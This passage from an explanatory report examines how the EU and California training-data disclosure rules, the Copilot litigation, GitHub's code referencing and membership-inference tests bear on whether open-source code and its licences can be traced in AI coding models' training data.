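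A public dataset is "large" if it supplies more than 3% of any one kind of data that the provider took from public datasets, measured after filtering. The more text a provider takes from public datasets, the larger a code dataset can be without being named. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of such text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The provider would have to name and link to a dataset the size of StarCoder2's source code (775 billion tokens), but not one the size of GPT-NL's code (232 billion). With 30 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 900 billion, and the provider would not have to name either.

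For crawled data, the provider lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models are not exempt. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026), for example, has completed the form for its open model Apertus 1.5. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model describes only the data it added, names the original model, and links to that model's summary if there is one. As with the `base_model` field on Hugging Face, readers may have to follow several links to reach the summary that covers most of the code.

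### Deadlines and enforcement

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models placed on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027, so if StarCoder2 counts as a general-purpose model, its summary is not yet due. Providers of these older models may omit information they cannot recover with reasonable effort, but they must state and justify the gaps.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) links to a Commission announcement that enforcement had begun on that date. The office can demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

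The office checks whether the provider has filled in the form correctly, not whether a particular work was in the training data. If the owner of a repository suspects that a summary is wrong, the Commission's notice refers them to mediation or the courts.

### How code from GitHub would appear on the form

Suppose Example Lab, the fictional company that makes `trio-coder`, trains a new model on all of public GitHub. What it must disclose depends on how it obtained the code.

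If the provider copied the repositories itself, they belong under crawled data, which includes anything the provider compiles from online sources. Providers list these sources by domain name, in the style of `example.com`, so hundreds of millions of repositories become one entry, `github.com`. A project that hosts its code on its own website could appear under its own domain name only if it supplied enough content to reach the top 10%.

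Example Lab would disclose more if it downloaded The Stack v2. If the dataset passed the 3% threshold, the summary would have to name and link to it, and the owner of `parsetree` could then search BigCode's list for the hash of `lexer.py`. A match would show only that the file was available to Example Lab, because a provider that uses part of a dataset has to describe its general approach to selecting that part but need not list the files it kept.

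Code can also come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The form treats Common Crawl as a single public dataset, so a provider that uses it does not have to list the archived websites. Code posted on a programming forum could reach the model this way without even the forum's domain appearing in the summary.

For private code licensed from a software company, Example Lab would tick "yes" and "text". The Commission asks for so little here because the rightsholders signed the agreements and already know about them. But if someone had pasted an outside developer's GPL file into the code, that developer would not have signed the agreement and would have no such knowledge of it.

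A company that runs its own code-hosting site might report the repositories in the form's user-data section, because that section covers content platforms. It would then describe the service in general terms.

None of these routes requires the provider to state the code's licences. The Commission acknowledges that free datasets can contain material whose licences restrict its use, including for training, but the form has no field for those licences. EU copyright law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and providers describe in the opt-out section how they respect such reservations. BigCode could describe its opt-out procedure there, but this would not show whether `lexer.py` was under MIT or the GPL.

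The Commission also recommends that providers voluntarily answer questions from rightsholders about domains missing from the list. This is little help to most code owners. `github.com` would probably be on the list already, and an answer about the whole domain would not tell the owner of `parsetree` whether `parsetree` was in the training data.

The European Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline", and providers may disclose more. The Commission suggests using the comments box for crawled data to add web addresses and the sources of individual works, so a provider with a training manifest could link to it there.

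### California's twelve categories

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to post documentation about its training data on their own website. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) explains that the law also covers companies that substantially modify a system, for instance by fine-tuning it.

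The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with at least twelve kinds of information. The left column below condenses the text of the law from AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The right column gives answers that Example Lab might post for `trio`, its dataset of four files:

| What the law requires | Possible answer for `trio` |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public code repositories |
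| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They teach the model to write programs |
| Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | 1 to 10 files |
| Types of data points | Python and JavaScript source files |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Includes copyrighted data |
| Whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets | Not purchased |
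| Whether they include personal information | No |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | None |
| When the data was collected | January 2026 |
| When the developer first used the datasets | February 2026 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | No |

These answers do not show that two of the four files are under the GPL or that a third has no licence. As with the G7's sensitivity element, the copyright answer would be the same for a dataset of MIT code. The next question is ambiguous for open-source software. Example Lab has bought nothing, but it could say it "licensed" `solve.py`, because the MIT licence permits anyone to use the file. Either way, the answer would not name the licence.

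Example Lab's answer to the first item may not even include the name GitHub. The law requires disclosure of the sources *or* owners of the datasets, and Example Lab assembled `trio` itself, so it could argue that its own name is enough, although a regulator might well disagree. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level".

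California may require more detail about licensed data than the EU does. If Example Lab licensed a private collection of code, it would only have to answer "yes" on the EU form, but its California documentation would have to give the collection's source or owner. The Commission asks for less detail about licensed data partly to protect trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no trade-secret provision.

The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. It does not exempt small companies or open-weight models.

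AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely route for enforcement, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The state Justice Department has since asked for money from that law's fund to monitor the disclosures.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published

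OpenAI, whose GPT models are widely used for programming, has completed the EU form for GPT-6 Astra. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl. The general description of other public datasets lists source code alongside reference materials and scientific content, but does not name any code dataset, repository or licence.

If OpenAI applied the 3% rule correctly, the summary implies that no public code dataset supplied more than 3% of the text the company took from public datasets. The training data could still include a great deal of code. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so readers cannot tell from these entries whether it changed code datasets between the three models.

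OpenAI's California disclosure is broader still, covering the company's systems together and dividing the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Code could belong to any of these groups. The disclosure gives around 2018 as the start of data collection, which excludes very little of the code on GitHub because repositories created earlier could still have been public then.

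The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's California document as a short summary that touches on all twelve categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. Goodwin expects smaller developers to copy these early examples. If they do, the large companies' reading of "high-level" could become the usual one before any court rules on it.

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, posted its own California disclosure on 30 December 2025. This too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. The company had sued to block the law the day before.

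### xAI's case against California

In *xAI v. Bonta*, a suit against California Attorney General Rob Bonta, xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gives the example of legal data, for which many developers would use court websites. A developer that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, could gain an advantage, and competitors who learned of the source would collect the same data. xAI adds that a new combination of public sources can itself be a trade secret. It also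 says that it restricts staff access to its datasets and binds employees to confidentiality.

xAI therefore argues that the law violates the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The owner of a trade secret has the right to keep others from knowing it, and publication would end that right.

xAI's compelled-speech claim is that California violates the First Amendment by forcing it to publish particular information. xAI also says that customers care how well a model performs, not what data went into it. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. xAI cites the law's exemptions as one sign that it singles out certain content. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers that argument weak, because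 exempting security and defence systems does not obviously discriminate between messages or viewpoints.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

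On the free-speech claim, Bernal found that the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He applied a less demanding test, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he said the court needed more evidence on whether the law went too far, and that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which is less than the likelihood of success required for an injunction.

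The vagueness claim concerns words that AB 2013 does not define, including "dataset" and "data point". Bernal observed that xAI used "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. "Data point" is a more serious problem for code, because Example Lab could count `trio` as three repositories, four files or about 480 lines, and its figures would not be comparable with another company's.

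xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California's reply, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), was that product information of this kind is "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, supported the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

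The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over. Developers must still publish their summaries while the appeal continues.

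### Would itemised lists be better?

Rightsholders can appeal to the purpose stated in Recital 107, because the domain name `github.com` alone does little to help the owner of `parsetree` enforce their rights. Rightsholders need to know whether the provider used their file and which licence it recorded. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, proposed a stricter form before the Commission published its own. It would have required providers to give the source and, where applicable, the licence of data from public repositories, and to list the top 5% of domains, or 100,000, with weights.

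The licence requirement would have made the form considerably more useful for code, even without a list of files. A provider could have reported how much of its code was permissive, copyleft or unlicensed. Readers could then have seen choices like BigCode's decision to keep files without a licence. They still could not have found wrong licence labels without knowing which files were included.

Developers who fear exposing their data selection have a stronger case against publishing a list of files than against publishing the summaries these laws require. GitHub is the obvious place to find code, so naming it reveals little, whereas a list of files would let a competitor copy the whole selection. Other projects have reused BigCode's selection, as its makers intended, but a company that sells access to its model has less reason to welcome such reuse.

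Open Future disputes that summaries would expose valuable secrets. Its paper *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the large developers all train on nearly the same public data, so their lists of top domains would be almost identical. This is plausible for code at the level of domains, but such similar lists would tell a rightsholder little. The argument does not answer the concern about file lists, because two companies can start from all of GitHub and keep very different files. An earlier Open Future paper argued more narrowly that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want. A provider could meet some requests for that information without publishing its whole selection, for example by proving whether a particular file was on a private list. A later section examines this method.

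Another objection is that developers cannot itemise copyrighted works even if they want to. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the necessary information often does not exist and cannot realistically be obtained. This is a strong argument against requiring a list of works and their owners, but not against requiring a list like BigCode's, which gives hashes and repositories and leaves owners to find their own files.

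In an October 2026 article, Orr doubts that more detailed lists would make companies accountable. He calls the early disclosures vague, but his main objection is that a list of contents shows what a company included but not why. Companies do not explain how their crawlers find and prioritise pages, although research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present improvised decisions as an orderly plan, so people outside the company cannot see which decisions they might have challenged.

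The Stack v2 supports much of this argument. BigCode's list shows that a file from `gridmath` was in the training data and one from `parsetree` was not, but not why BigCode removed copyleft code or how it chose between near-duplicates. Readers know this only from a paper by Lozhkov and colleagues.

BigCode described its labelling method openly, but that description alone would not have revealed the licence errors. Jahanshahi and Mockus could measure the conflicts only because they had the list of hashes. The EU form and AB 2013 ask for some information about processing and for general descriptions of the data, but a researcher could not repeat that audit from either summary.

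## The Copilot lawsuit and matching a model's output to public code

The laws in Europe and California leave programmers to enforce their own licences. The best-known attempt is *Doe v. GitHub*, a proposed class action over Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The programmers say that Copilot reproduces their open-source code without the names, copyright notices and licence terms that belong with it. On 16 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim that this amounts to illegally removing the notices.

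The court did not decide whether training on open-source code breaks the licences, and two contract claims remain before the trial court. GitHub offers Copilot users a check that searches public repositories for code matching what Copilot has just written, which works without a list of training files.

### From the 2022 complaint to the appeal

Two anonymous developers filed the original complaint in November 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which developed Codex, the model behind Copilot. Three more developers joined later (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI*). According to the complaint, the training data included "all available public GitHub repositories".

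The programmers sued over the licences' conditions for passing on code, not for ordinary copyright infringement. Eleven of the licences that GitHub suggests for new repositories require copies and derived works to credit the owner and include the copyright notice and licence text. Open-source licences generally do not restrict how people use the code, so the programmers could not easily argue that training itself was an infringing use, as the law firm Skadden (2023) explains.

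Judge Jon Tigar narrowed the case in stages. In May 2023 he dismissed most of the original claims, including fraud and false designation of origin, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He later found that federal copyright law overrode the state-law claims, such as unjust enrichment and negligence. According to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, only the three of the five programmers who had given examples of Copilot producing their code could seek damages at that stage. The other two could ask only for an order against future copying.

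In mid-2024 Tigar also dismissed the rest of the claim about copyright notices, because the programmers had not plausibly alleged that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website that follows AI lawsuits, reported that the contract claims survived. On 27 September 2024 he allowed an immediate appeal of the dismissal, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Normally the programmers would have had to wait for the whole case to end.

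### Copyright management information

The appeal concerned section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section protects copyright management information (CMI), which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms attached to a work. In the example file `solve.py`, a header reading "Copyright 2021 the gridmath developers, MIT licence" would be CMI.

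Section 1202(b) forbids three acts when the copyright owner has not authorised them:

1. intentionally removing or altering CMI;
2. distributing CMI while knowing that someone has removed or altered it;
3. distributing works or copies while knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI.

The person must also know, or have reason to know, that the act will help or conceal an infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and the owner does not have to prove financial loss. The 2022 complaint put the minimum total at $9 billion, on the assumption that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one piece of code that violated section 1202 in three ways.

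### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The court first considered whether the programmers had standing, meaning an injury, or a risk of one, real enough to let them bring the claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) notes their allegation that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code and does so more often as the model grows. The complaint included examples it called "essentially verbatim". The court accepted that these allegations showed a substantial risk of injury, so the programmers had standing.

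The plaintiffs lost on their "output" theory, which was that Copilot removes copyright management information (CMI) whenever it reproduces code without the notice. A developer who copies `solve.py` and deletes the header has removed CMI from an existing copy. In the court's view, Copilot instead creates a new work that never contained the header, so the claim failed even for the nearly verbatim examples.

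The "input" theory was that the companies removed the notices when they prepared the code for training. The court declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited the argument by not making clear enough that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Whether removing notices from training files is lawful therefore remains open in the Ninth Circuit.

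Tigar asked whether the output was identical to the original. The court applied a somewhat different test, under which a plaintiff must allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works", according to a passage quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting the defendants, acknowledges that the ruling gives AI companies no blanket immunity. Similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. A long verbatim passage could support a future claim, but the plaintiff would also need facts about how the notice disappeared.

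Those facts are in the company's data-processing records. BigCode, for example, removed names and email addresses from StarCoder2's training files. Its published hashes identify the original files, including any notices in them, but a reader needs a separate description of the processing to know what happened to those notices. A plaintiff making an input claim would also have to show that the company acted with the knowledge that section 1202(b) requires, and a company that removed names to protect privacy could dispute that it had that knowledge.

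A different appeals court has since let news publishers pursue an input claim. McDermott (2026) reports in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that on 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit overturned the dismissal of a suit by Raw Story and AlterNet, which allege that OpenAI stripped CMI from their articles before training ChatGPT. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, two of the three judges found that the publishers had standing because the alleged removal process itself involved unauthorised copying. The third judge thought the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the CMI in place.

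The two rulings do not contradict each other. The Second Circuit decided only that the publishers may sue, not whether OpenAI broke section 1202(b), and the Ninth Circuit did not rule on the input theory. Other AI companies are already relying on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about section 1202(b). PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling one day later against music publishers who are suing over song lyrics.

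### The arguments over removal

The programmers' best argument is that the author loses the same thing whether a company deletes the header from `solve.py` and distributes the file or Copilot generates a verbatim copy of the code without the header. In both cases, users don't learn who wrote the code or on what terms they may use it. Under the court's reading, a company can avoid section 1202(b) by distributing a tool that reproduces code without its notices, as long as nobody can show that the company removed a notice from an existing copy.

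STM, a trade association for academic publishers, supported the programmers, arguing that Tigar's requirement of identical copies conflicts with the wording and purpose of the DMCA and with international copyright treaties. It also pointed out that text is particularly easy to alter. If section 1202(b) covered only identical copies, someone could delete a notice, rename a few variables and escape liability. This objection applies less to the Ninth Circuit's test, under which courts look at the removal and treat similarity as evidence.

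The defendants' side had a simpler argument, based on the statute's wording, that nobody can remove a notice from something that never had one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned against turning the section into a rule about notices that are missing from new works (EFF, 2025). The defendants' supporters feared that the programmers' claim, though based on the removal of CMI, would in practice create a general right to attribution. A programmer who had once read a sorting function and later wrote a similar one without the original author's name could then face a claim for at least $2,500.

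The defendants' reading fits the words "remove or alter" better. Authors would still have a remedy for verbatim copying under that reading, because reproducing a substantial, original passage can infringe copyright even if no one deleted a header. The programmers did not claim infringement, which would have invited a defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. American authors must also normally register a work before suing for infringement, and few open-source developers do.

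### Whether licence terms apply to a model

The two claims left in the trial court are for breach of contract, one over the conditions in the open-source licences and the other over the sale of licensed code. Neither depends on section 1202(b), so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about removal does not settle them.

A licence could apply when the company copies the code for training, when it distributes the weights, or when the model produces code for a user. The arguments differ at each point:

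| Point | Why the terms might apply | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Training copies | The company copies whole files, and the licence permits copying only on its terms | Most conditions start with distribution, and the company keeps these copies to itself |
| Weights | If a model can reproduce a file, its weights arguably contain a copy of the file or a work derived from it | The weights are numbers adjusted on millions of files, most of which the model cannot reproduce |
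| Output | A long verbatim passage is a copy of part of the program, and the provider delivers it to the user | Most output does not match any one file, and copyright may not protect short, common passages |

The case for applying the licence terms is strongest when the output is verbatim. The MIT licence requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". If Copilot reproduces most of `solve.py`, its output is plausibly a substantial portion, and a user who ships that code without the notice would be in breach even if they had never heard of `gridmath`. If Copilot reproduces only one short function, a court would first have to decide whether that function was a substantial portion.

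GitHub has a further defence that other model makers lack. Under its terms of service, people who upload code give GitHub permission to store it, analyse it and show it to other users, separately from any open-source licence. GitHub can argue that this covers training. But the same terms bar GitHub from selling users' content, and they do not obviously give OpenAI any rights. The permission also does not cover files that belong to someone other than the uploader. For example, the `gridmath` developers could not give GitHub rights in `lexer.py`, because the developer of `parsetree` owns it.

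Copyleft terms would cause more trouble if they applied to weights. A model trained on both GPL-2.0-only and Apache-2.0 code would then have the same conflict as the `tally` program, and nobody could lawfully distribute it. This risk explains why some dataset makers leave out copyleft code without waiting for a court to decide, but it does not show that the GPL doesn't apply to weights.

For a contract claim, the programmers also have to show which files the companies used and what each file's licence required. A training manifest with accurate licences would give every affected author much of this information. Without one, authors have to search the model's output for their own code or ask a court to order disclosure.

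### How GitHub's code referencing works

GitHub does not publish a training manifest for Copilot, but its code-referencing feature can tell users when a suggestion resembles public code. GitHub's documentation describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Copilot writes a suggestion.
2. The software takes the suggestion together with some of the code around it, about 150 characters in all, and compares it with an index of public repositories on GitHub.
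3. If it finds a match, the next step depends on a setting that the user or their employer chooses. One option blocks the suggestion, and the other lets Copilot show it.
4. If the user accepts a matching suggestion, the editor records links to the files that contain the code and names any licences it found for them. In Copilot's chat window, a note below the answer leads to the same information.

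The user then has to decide whether to add the notice the licence requires, rewrite the code or leave it out. Code referencing does not add the notice automatically.

GitHub reports that less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. Many suggestions are only a line or two long and unlikely to match anything distinctive, so the rate may not apply to the whole files that Copilot now writes when it works as an agent.

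The minimum length is fairly short. Suppose `solve.py` contains this function, which is just over 150 characters long:

```python
def midpoint(points):
    total_x = sum(p[0] for p in points)
    total_y = sum(p[1] for p in points)
    return total_x / len(points), total_y / len(points)
```

If Copilot produced the same four lines, code referencing could link them to `gridmath` and report the MIT licence. The match would not prove that Copilot had learned them from `gridmath`. The function is simple enough that many programmers could have written it independently, and copyright may not protect it.

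The opposite error occurs when Copilot changes the names:

```python
def centre(vertices):
    sx = sum(v[0] for v in vertices)
    sy = sum(v[1] for v in vertices)
    return sx / len(vertices), sy / len(vertices)
```

This version does the same calculation in the same order, but little of its text matches the original. GitHub says it looks for near matches as well as exact ones, but text comparison becomes unreliable when enough names change, and even less reliable if the model also reorders the steps or translates the function into another programming language. A missed match hardly matters for a function this simple, but it would matter for a long and original algorithm, where a reworked version may still be a derived work under the licence.

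### What the index leaves out

Code referencing searches only public repositories on GitHub, although Copilot may have learned from copies of code in private repositories or on other sites. GitHub updates the search index every few months, so the index can miss recent code and projects that their owners deleted before the last update. A file can therefore be in a model's training data but not in the index, or the other way round.

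The index also doesn't show which matching file is the original. Suppose Copilot reproduces part of `lexer.py`. If both repositories are on GitHub, the user may see links to `parsetree` under the GPL and `gridmath` under MIT, but not which project copied from the other. If `parsetree` is only on its owner's website, the user sees only `gridmath` and may conclude that the MIT licence applies. The wrong licence labels in The Stack v2 arose the same way, and the file histories that Jahanshahi and Mockus used to find them would help here too.

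Code referencing is often more practical than a training manifest for someone using Copilot. They need to know whether the 20 lines on their screen came from someone else, which they can't check against a list of whole-file hashes. BigCode's full-text index and data portrait can help them check passages, but only against BigCode's own training data.

Authors get much less from it. The results appear in the editor of the person who accepted the suggestion, so the owner of `parsetree` does not learn that Copilot has reproduced `lexer.py`. The owner could try to prompt Copilot into reproducing the file, but a failed attempt would not show that the file was absent from the training data.

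### Can models name the licence themselves?

A coding model could also state the licence when it reproduces someone's code. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a test called *LiCoEval* to measure how well models do this. Programmers who solve the same small problem often write nearly the same code, so the researchers set "striking similarity" as their standard for copying, meaning a resemblance too close for independent creation to be a plausible explanation.

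"LiCoEval: Evaluating LLMs on License Compliance in Code Generation" tested 14 models by having them complete functions based on real open-source code and comparing the results with the originals. Where a result was strikingly similar, it also checked whether the model gave accurate licence information. Even the top-performing models produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models failed to give accurate licence information for that code, particularly when the original was under a copyleft licence.

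These rates are similar to GitHub's figure of less than 1%, but measure something different. GitHub counts matches of about 150 characters in everyday use. *LiCoEval* applies a stricter standard of similarity but starts from existing functions, which makes reproduction more likely. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

The poor licence answers are not surprising, because many source files have no licence notice. A model trained on such files may learn a function well even if nothing in its training data connects the function to a licence. If a model learned `lexer.py` from the copy in `gridmath`, it could correctly name the licence of that copy and still be wrong about the code's original licence.

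A user can also ask the assistant for links to similar code. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) examined 243 code snippets from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, and 194 from Google's Gemini. The researchers compared each snippet with the pages the assistant had linked to. They judged 66% of Bing Copilot's links and 28% of Gemini's relevant to the code.

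*CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a code editor extension that adds a check on the links. The extension uses a language model with web search to find pages that might contain the generated code, then discards pages whose code is not similar enough. It shows the licence if it can find one. Because it searches the web, it can find code that is not on GitHub. Early results suggest that it filters out unrelated links well, but a close match may still be someone else's copy of the original.

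### Do the weights contain copies?

Output matching checks code only after a model has written it. If the weights contain copies of the training files, their licences may apply as soon as a company distributes the model. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this kind of question in November 2025, in cases about song lyrics and photographs.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which manages rights for composers and songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for the output they prompt. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained a reproduction of them under German copyright law. It held that the exception for text and data mining did not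 apply, because the exception covers copies made for analysis and not works that remain in the finished model. This was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal.

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training during the trial, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. That left a narrower claim about importing an infringing article. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

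The courts disagreed partly because the evidence and the legal questions differed. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had output almost word for word, and asked whether the model contained a reproduction. The London court considered whether a model that stored no photographs could still be an infringing copy because its makers had trained it on photographs. Neither ruling binds an American court in a dispute about code.

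For open-source licences, the difference between these views matters most when a company lets people download its weights. Suppose anyone can get `solve.py` out of `trio-coder` with a simple prompt. By the Munich court's reasoning, Example Lab distributes a copy of `solve.py` with every download and should include the MIT notice. The weights contain no copy by the London court's reasoning, so the notice matters only if the model outputs the code. Even on the Munich view, the duty would cover only files the model has memorised, and identifying them requires testing the model.

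## What a model's weights can and cannot show about its training data

GitHub's code referencing checks whatever code Copilot writes, and the Munich court relied on lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. Someone who can run a model directly can test it more systematically. To replace a bill of materials, such tests would have to identify everything in the training set, or at least show whether it included a particular file and identify that file's source repository and licence.

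The weights are too small to hold a list of file hashes. Tests of whether a single file was in the training data usually do only a little better than guessing, although a planted marker or a long reproduced passage can give good evidence that it was. A file's licence is the hardest to recover, because two copies under different licences can be identical in the training data.

### How much a model can memorise

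*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the most that a model can memorise by using text without patterns. Each sequence has 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits of information (2¹¹ = 2,048), and a sequence carries 704. A model can't work out random tokens from general rules, so it can predict them only by memorising them.

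The researchers used data compression to count the memorised bits. A program can use a model's predictions to shorten a text. A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. If a trained model's predictions compress one of the 704-bit random sequences to 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604.

Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of sequences. The number of bits a model memorised rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million weights, for example. The average limit was 3.51 bits per weight for weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for weights stored in 32. They give 3.6 as a round figure.

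At that rate, a model with 15 billion weights, the size of the largest StarCoder2, could memorise 54 billion bits, or 6.75 gigabytes. At 20 bytes each, the hashes of the 583 million files that Jahanshahi and Mockus examined take up 11.7 gigabytes. Sorting the hashes and storing only the gaps between them would reduce this to about 9.6 gigabytes, which is still more than the model could memorise.

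This comparison overstates the room the weights have for the list, because it assumes they hold nothing else. StarCoder2's weights also have to hold what it learned about programming. BigCode trained it on code, not hashes, so a tester could get a file's hash only by making the model reproduce the whole file exactly. Even an exact reproduction would not give the original file's hash if BigCode had removed names or email addresses from the file before training.

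The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is not the same for all models, and it may be too low because training does not find the best possible weights. Nobody has measured it in this way at 15 billion weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates between 2 and 4 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits in a similar experiment with models that learned random labels. Across these estimates, a 15-billion-weight model could hold between 1.5 and 7.5 gigabytes, so the list of hashes does not fit even at the highest estimate.

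Recognising a file takes much less space than listing it. A Bloom filter is a compact index that matches every item in a set but wrongly matches a small share of other items. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per item, or 0.7 gigabytes for 583 million files. This is less than the lowest estimate of the model's capacity, so the size of the weights does not rule out testing whether individual files were in the training data.

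Even a perfect memory of this kind would not give a list of only the training files. Running all 26 billion file versions in World of Code through a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would return the 583 million training files along with about 250 million others. Training a model does not build such a filter, so only experiments can show how much of a trace each file leaves in the model.

### How a membership test works

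Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given file was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the file, which is the average number of bits per token in the compression scheme above. Perplexity, the measure Kotti and colleagues use, expresses the same quantity differently. Training lowers the loss on the training files, so a low loss suggests that a file was among them.

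But the loss is also low on any file that is easy to predict, such as a list of standard settings. Testers can allow for this with a reference model, which is a second model that, ideally, did not have the file in its training data. They subtract the reference model's loss from the tested model's loss. Suppose someone tests `trio-coder` on two files and gets these invented results:

| File | In the training data? | Loss under `trio-coder` | Loss under the reference model | Difference |
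|---|---|---|---|---|
| `solve.py` | Yes | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| `settings.py` | No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The loss alone would point to `settings.py`, which both models find easy. The difference points to `solve.py`, which only `trio-coder` predicts unusually well.

The tester then chooses a threshold and counts every file that scores beyond it as training data. The true-positive rate is the share of training files that the test identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other files that it wrongly identifies as training data. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise the test's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen training file as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen outside file. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

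In a licence dispute, a test's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate matters more than its AUC. A test that is right 70% of the time on average is of little use to a court if it wrongly flags many companies.

### How well the tests work

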